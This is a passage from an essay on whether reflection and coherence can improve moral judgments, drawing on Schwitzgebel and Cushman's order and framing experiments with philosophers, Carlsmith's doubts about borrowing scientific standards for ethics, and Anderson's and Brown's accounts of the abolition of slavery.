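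For a second study, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two trolley cases that used a runaway boxcar instead of a trolley. One was the usual choice of whether to divert it. In the other, someone could stop it either by pushing a hiker in front of it or by dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

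| Action | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the boxcar | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Dropping a person | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Pushing the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Of the people who read about diverting first, 24 per cent rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about pushing first. These figures combine the philosophers with the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference in how much the order affected philosophers and other academics, though the sample was large enough to detect even a small one.

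The researchers had told a random half of the participants to reflect. This group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case. The extra thought changed their answers, since 39 per cent rated the two actions the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases affected their answers just as much as it affected the others'.

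The wording of a problem had an even larger effect. In one example, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. All participants had the same options, but some read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble in the "saved" wording and 79 per cent in the "die" wording. Among other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Reflection didn't shrink this effect either, nor did claiming expertise on framing effects.

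A minute and a half is not much time to think, which limits what the instruction to reflect can show. But 40 per cent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, presumably after much longer thought, and the order affected them no less. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two actions the same when diverting came first and 56 per cent when it came second, a larger shift than other philosophers showed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against making much of that difference, because they compared many subgroups, some of them small.

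A more interesting defence is that participants may have been learning from the first case they read. Someone who has just thought about pushing a hiker to his death may notice something troubling about diverting the boxcar that they would otherwise miss. The first rating would then be less informed, and a difference between the two orders would not be a sign of irrationality. But most of the philosophers already knew both kinds of case, so they had little to learn, and they were no more consistent than the other participants. A cleaner test would let everyone revise both ratings after reading both cases. If the groups still disagreed, the order would have affected their considered opinions as well as their first reactions.

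The psychologist David Mandel defended people's sensitivity to the wording by suggesting that they read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the same wording should have had the same effect whenever it appeared. But people who had just seen the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers. Those findings surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves. They still suspect that the order of the cases wouldn't sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, but they have found no level of expertise that protects against this effect.

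None of these experiments shows which answer is better. The people who read about diverting the boxcar first were closer to the truth only if diverting it is right. A procedure that gave the same answer in every order would have removed one source of arbitrariness, but it could still leave a mistaken starting view uncorrected. The schoolmaster, for example, would reach the same view of wives in whatever order he read his books.

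### Setting aside trusted judgments

Haslett complained that moral theories have no new observations to predict. A tester can create a substitute for such observations by hiding some of a person's judgments, building a principle from the rest, and checking whether the principle predicts the hidden ones.

The schoolmaster held five opinions before he began adjusting them: that widows may own property, that husbands may, that wives may not, that a wife needs permission to work, and that her husband should cast her vote. Suppose the tester hides one opinion at a time and looks for the principle that best fits the other four. The authority principle fits best each time. It correctly predicts the hidden opinion in four cases and makes no prediction about widows. The freedom principle does equally well with the doctor's five opinions, missing only the one about voting. Both principles therefore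 pass with four out of five, even though they contradict each other about whether wives may own property or work without permission.

This check does detect principles that merely list someone's opinions. If the schoolmaster had simply called his opinions principles, the remaining four would not have predicted the fifth. A principle that predicts hidden judgments captures a real pattern in someone's outlook. That is valuable if the aim is to be faithful to the outlook, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a good one.

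The check is harder to pass if the hidden judgments come from a different part of the person's life. Suppose a former pupil of the schoolmaster marries, and her husband gambles away everything her father left her. The schoolmaster is outraged, and would be just as outraged on reflection. The authority principle implies that the husband was entitled to the money, so it fails the check because it conflicts with a judgment the schoolmaster trusts. He might still keep the principle and decide that his outrage was sentimental, but he would have learned of a conflict that he couldn't have found by examining only his five original opinions.

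### Borrowing standards from science and mathematics

Researchers can most easily tell whether a procedure improves people's answers when they already know the correct ones. Coherence methods, for example, have measurably improved language models at arithmetic and at spotting common misconceptions. A natural proposal is to find out which standards of reasoning work best in science and mathematics and use them in ethics. On this view, if scientists do well to prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, people should give simplicity the same weight when it conflicts with their moral intuitions. Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea and credits the philosopher Nick Beckstead for discussion of it.

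Carlsmith asks why the standards should carry over from science to values. A scientist prefers simple theories in order to be accurate. If only the procedure that produced a set of values makes it accurate, that reason disappears, and a person could just as well use some other standard. One possible answer, Carlsmith notes, is that people already use these standards when they think about values, or would after idealisation. But then the standards would get their authority from people's attitudes, and the standards' success in physics would no longer matter.

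How good the proposal is depends on what "correct" means. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth can hope that it is simple, like scientific truth, but needs some reason to think so. If the aim is to be faithful to a person's own values, there is less reason to favour simplicity, because evolution, parents and accident have probably given most people complicated values. Vera, for instance, would lose her special concern for her children under a method that strongly favoured simple principles. If the aim is agreement, simple principles have a practical advantage, because people can understand and check them more easily.

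Some standards carry over easily because moral judgments often depend on facts. Whether women can keep accounts is an empirical question, and the schoolmaster should answer it by examining accounts that women have kept.

Skill at checkable problems doesn't guarantee steady moral judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of cognitive reflection. Yet the order and wording of moral cases swayed philosophers as much as anyone else. It therefore seems sensible to treat checkable questions as a minimum standard. A procedure that makes people worse at arithmetic, or more confident in false predictions, deserves suspicion on every subject, but good results on checkable questions don't establish that a procedure can improve anyone's values.

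Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias more than expertise and reflection did. A weather forecaster gets feedback the next morning. In ethics, the closest equivalent may be to change how people live and then hear from everyone affected.

### The abolition of slavery

Abolition looks like a natural experiment, since whole societies once accepted slavery and hardly anyone now defends it. Qiu and colleagues use it to argue that coherence can expose moral errors. They say people recognised that slavery was wrong because it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights. They also describe the idea of universal rights as one of the new "incoming observations" that reveal such errors.

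If the idea of universal rights was new, as this description implies, then making existing beliefs coherent was not enough, and people needed a better input. Calling the idea an observation also makes it sound harder to reject than it was. A slaveholder who noticed the contradiction could restore consistency by freeing his slaves, but he could equally do so by denying that everyone had rights, or that "everyone" included Africans.

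People could also leave the contradiction unresolved for a long time. The American Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men are created equal, but slavery remained legal in parts of the country until 1865.

British abolition involved much more than argument. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes mass petitions to parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. The French Revolution then made universal rights more prominent, but the campaign stalled during the conservative backlash against it. The campaign recovered thanks to persistent activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

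The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson mostly credits this kind of contention and practical experience. She uses the example of John Newton, a former slave trader. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises his story. Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and he looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Before then, he had plenty of time for private reflection. One man's biography can't prove that the movement changed his mind, but it fits her view better than the view that people only had to think their principles through.

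In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson says that the societies that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, carried out "experiments in living". They had to find out what free labour would be like, and freed people fought over its terms. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them. Including them in the interpretation is important because people can judge the same result differently. If freed people leave a sugar estate to grow food on their own land, the planter may conclude that the experiment has failed, while the farmers may see their move as freedom.

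If Anderson is right, coherence still played a part. A petition that appealed to Christian mercy or British liberty relied on its readers to notice that slavery contradicted those values, and protest made the contradiction harder to ignore. But protest also brought in judgments that a procedure might otherwise have left out. Enslaved people knew things about slavery that their owners did not, yet they would have failed Rawls's conditions, as the widow did, because they stood to gain from abolition and had every reason to be angry.

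Abolition is weaker evidence than it appears that different cultures reach the same values through reflection. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, says that the right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century. But the historian Christopher Brown, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, argues that a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. If abolition had been inevitable, he would expect several independent movements. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the start of the British campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath.

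So the agreement among countries today is not independent evidence, just as it wouldn't be if five people repeated what the same teacher told them. The earlier failure to converge doesn't count for much against abolition either. People in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves sometimes rebelled, but the people with the power to end it usually profited from it.

Anderson also asks how anyone can know that abolition was a case of moral learning without assuming that present beliefs are right. One way is to compare how people came to hold the old and new beliefs. Slaveholders lived off slavery and would probably have approved of it whether or not it was wrong, so their approval was poor evidence that it was acceptable. Enslaved people had an interest in the opposite direction. The British families who gave up sugar had less to gain from condemning slavery and a small reason not to,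 so self-interest is a weaker explanation of their judgment. They might still have been following a religious fashion, but someone undecided about slavery could see that their judgment was better evidence than the slaveholders'.
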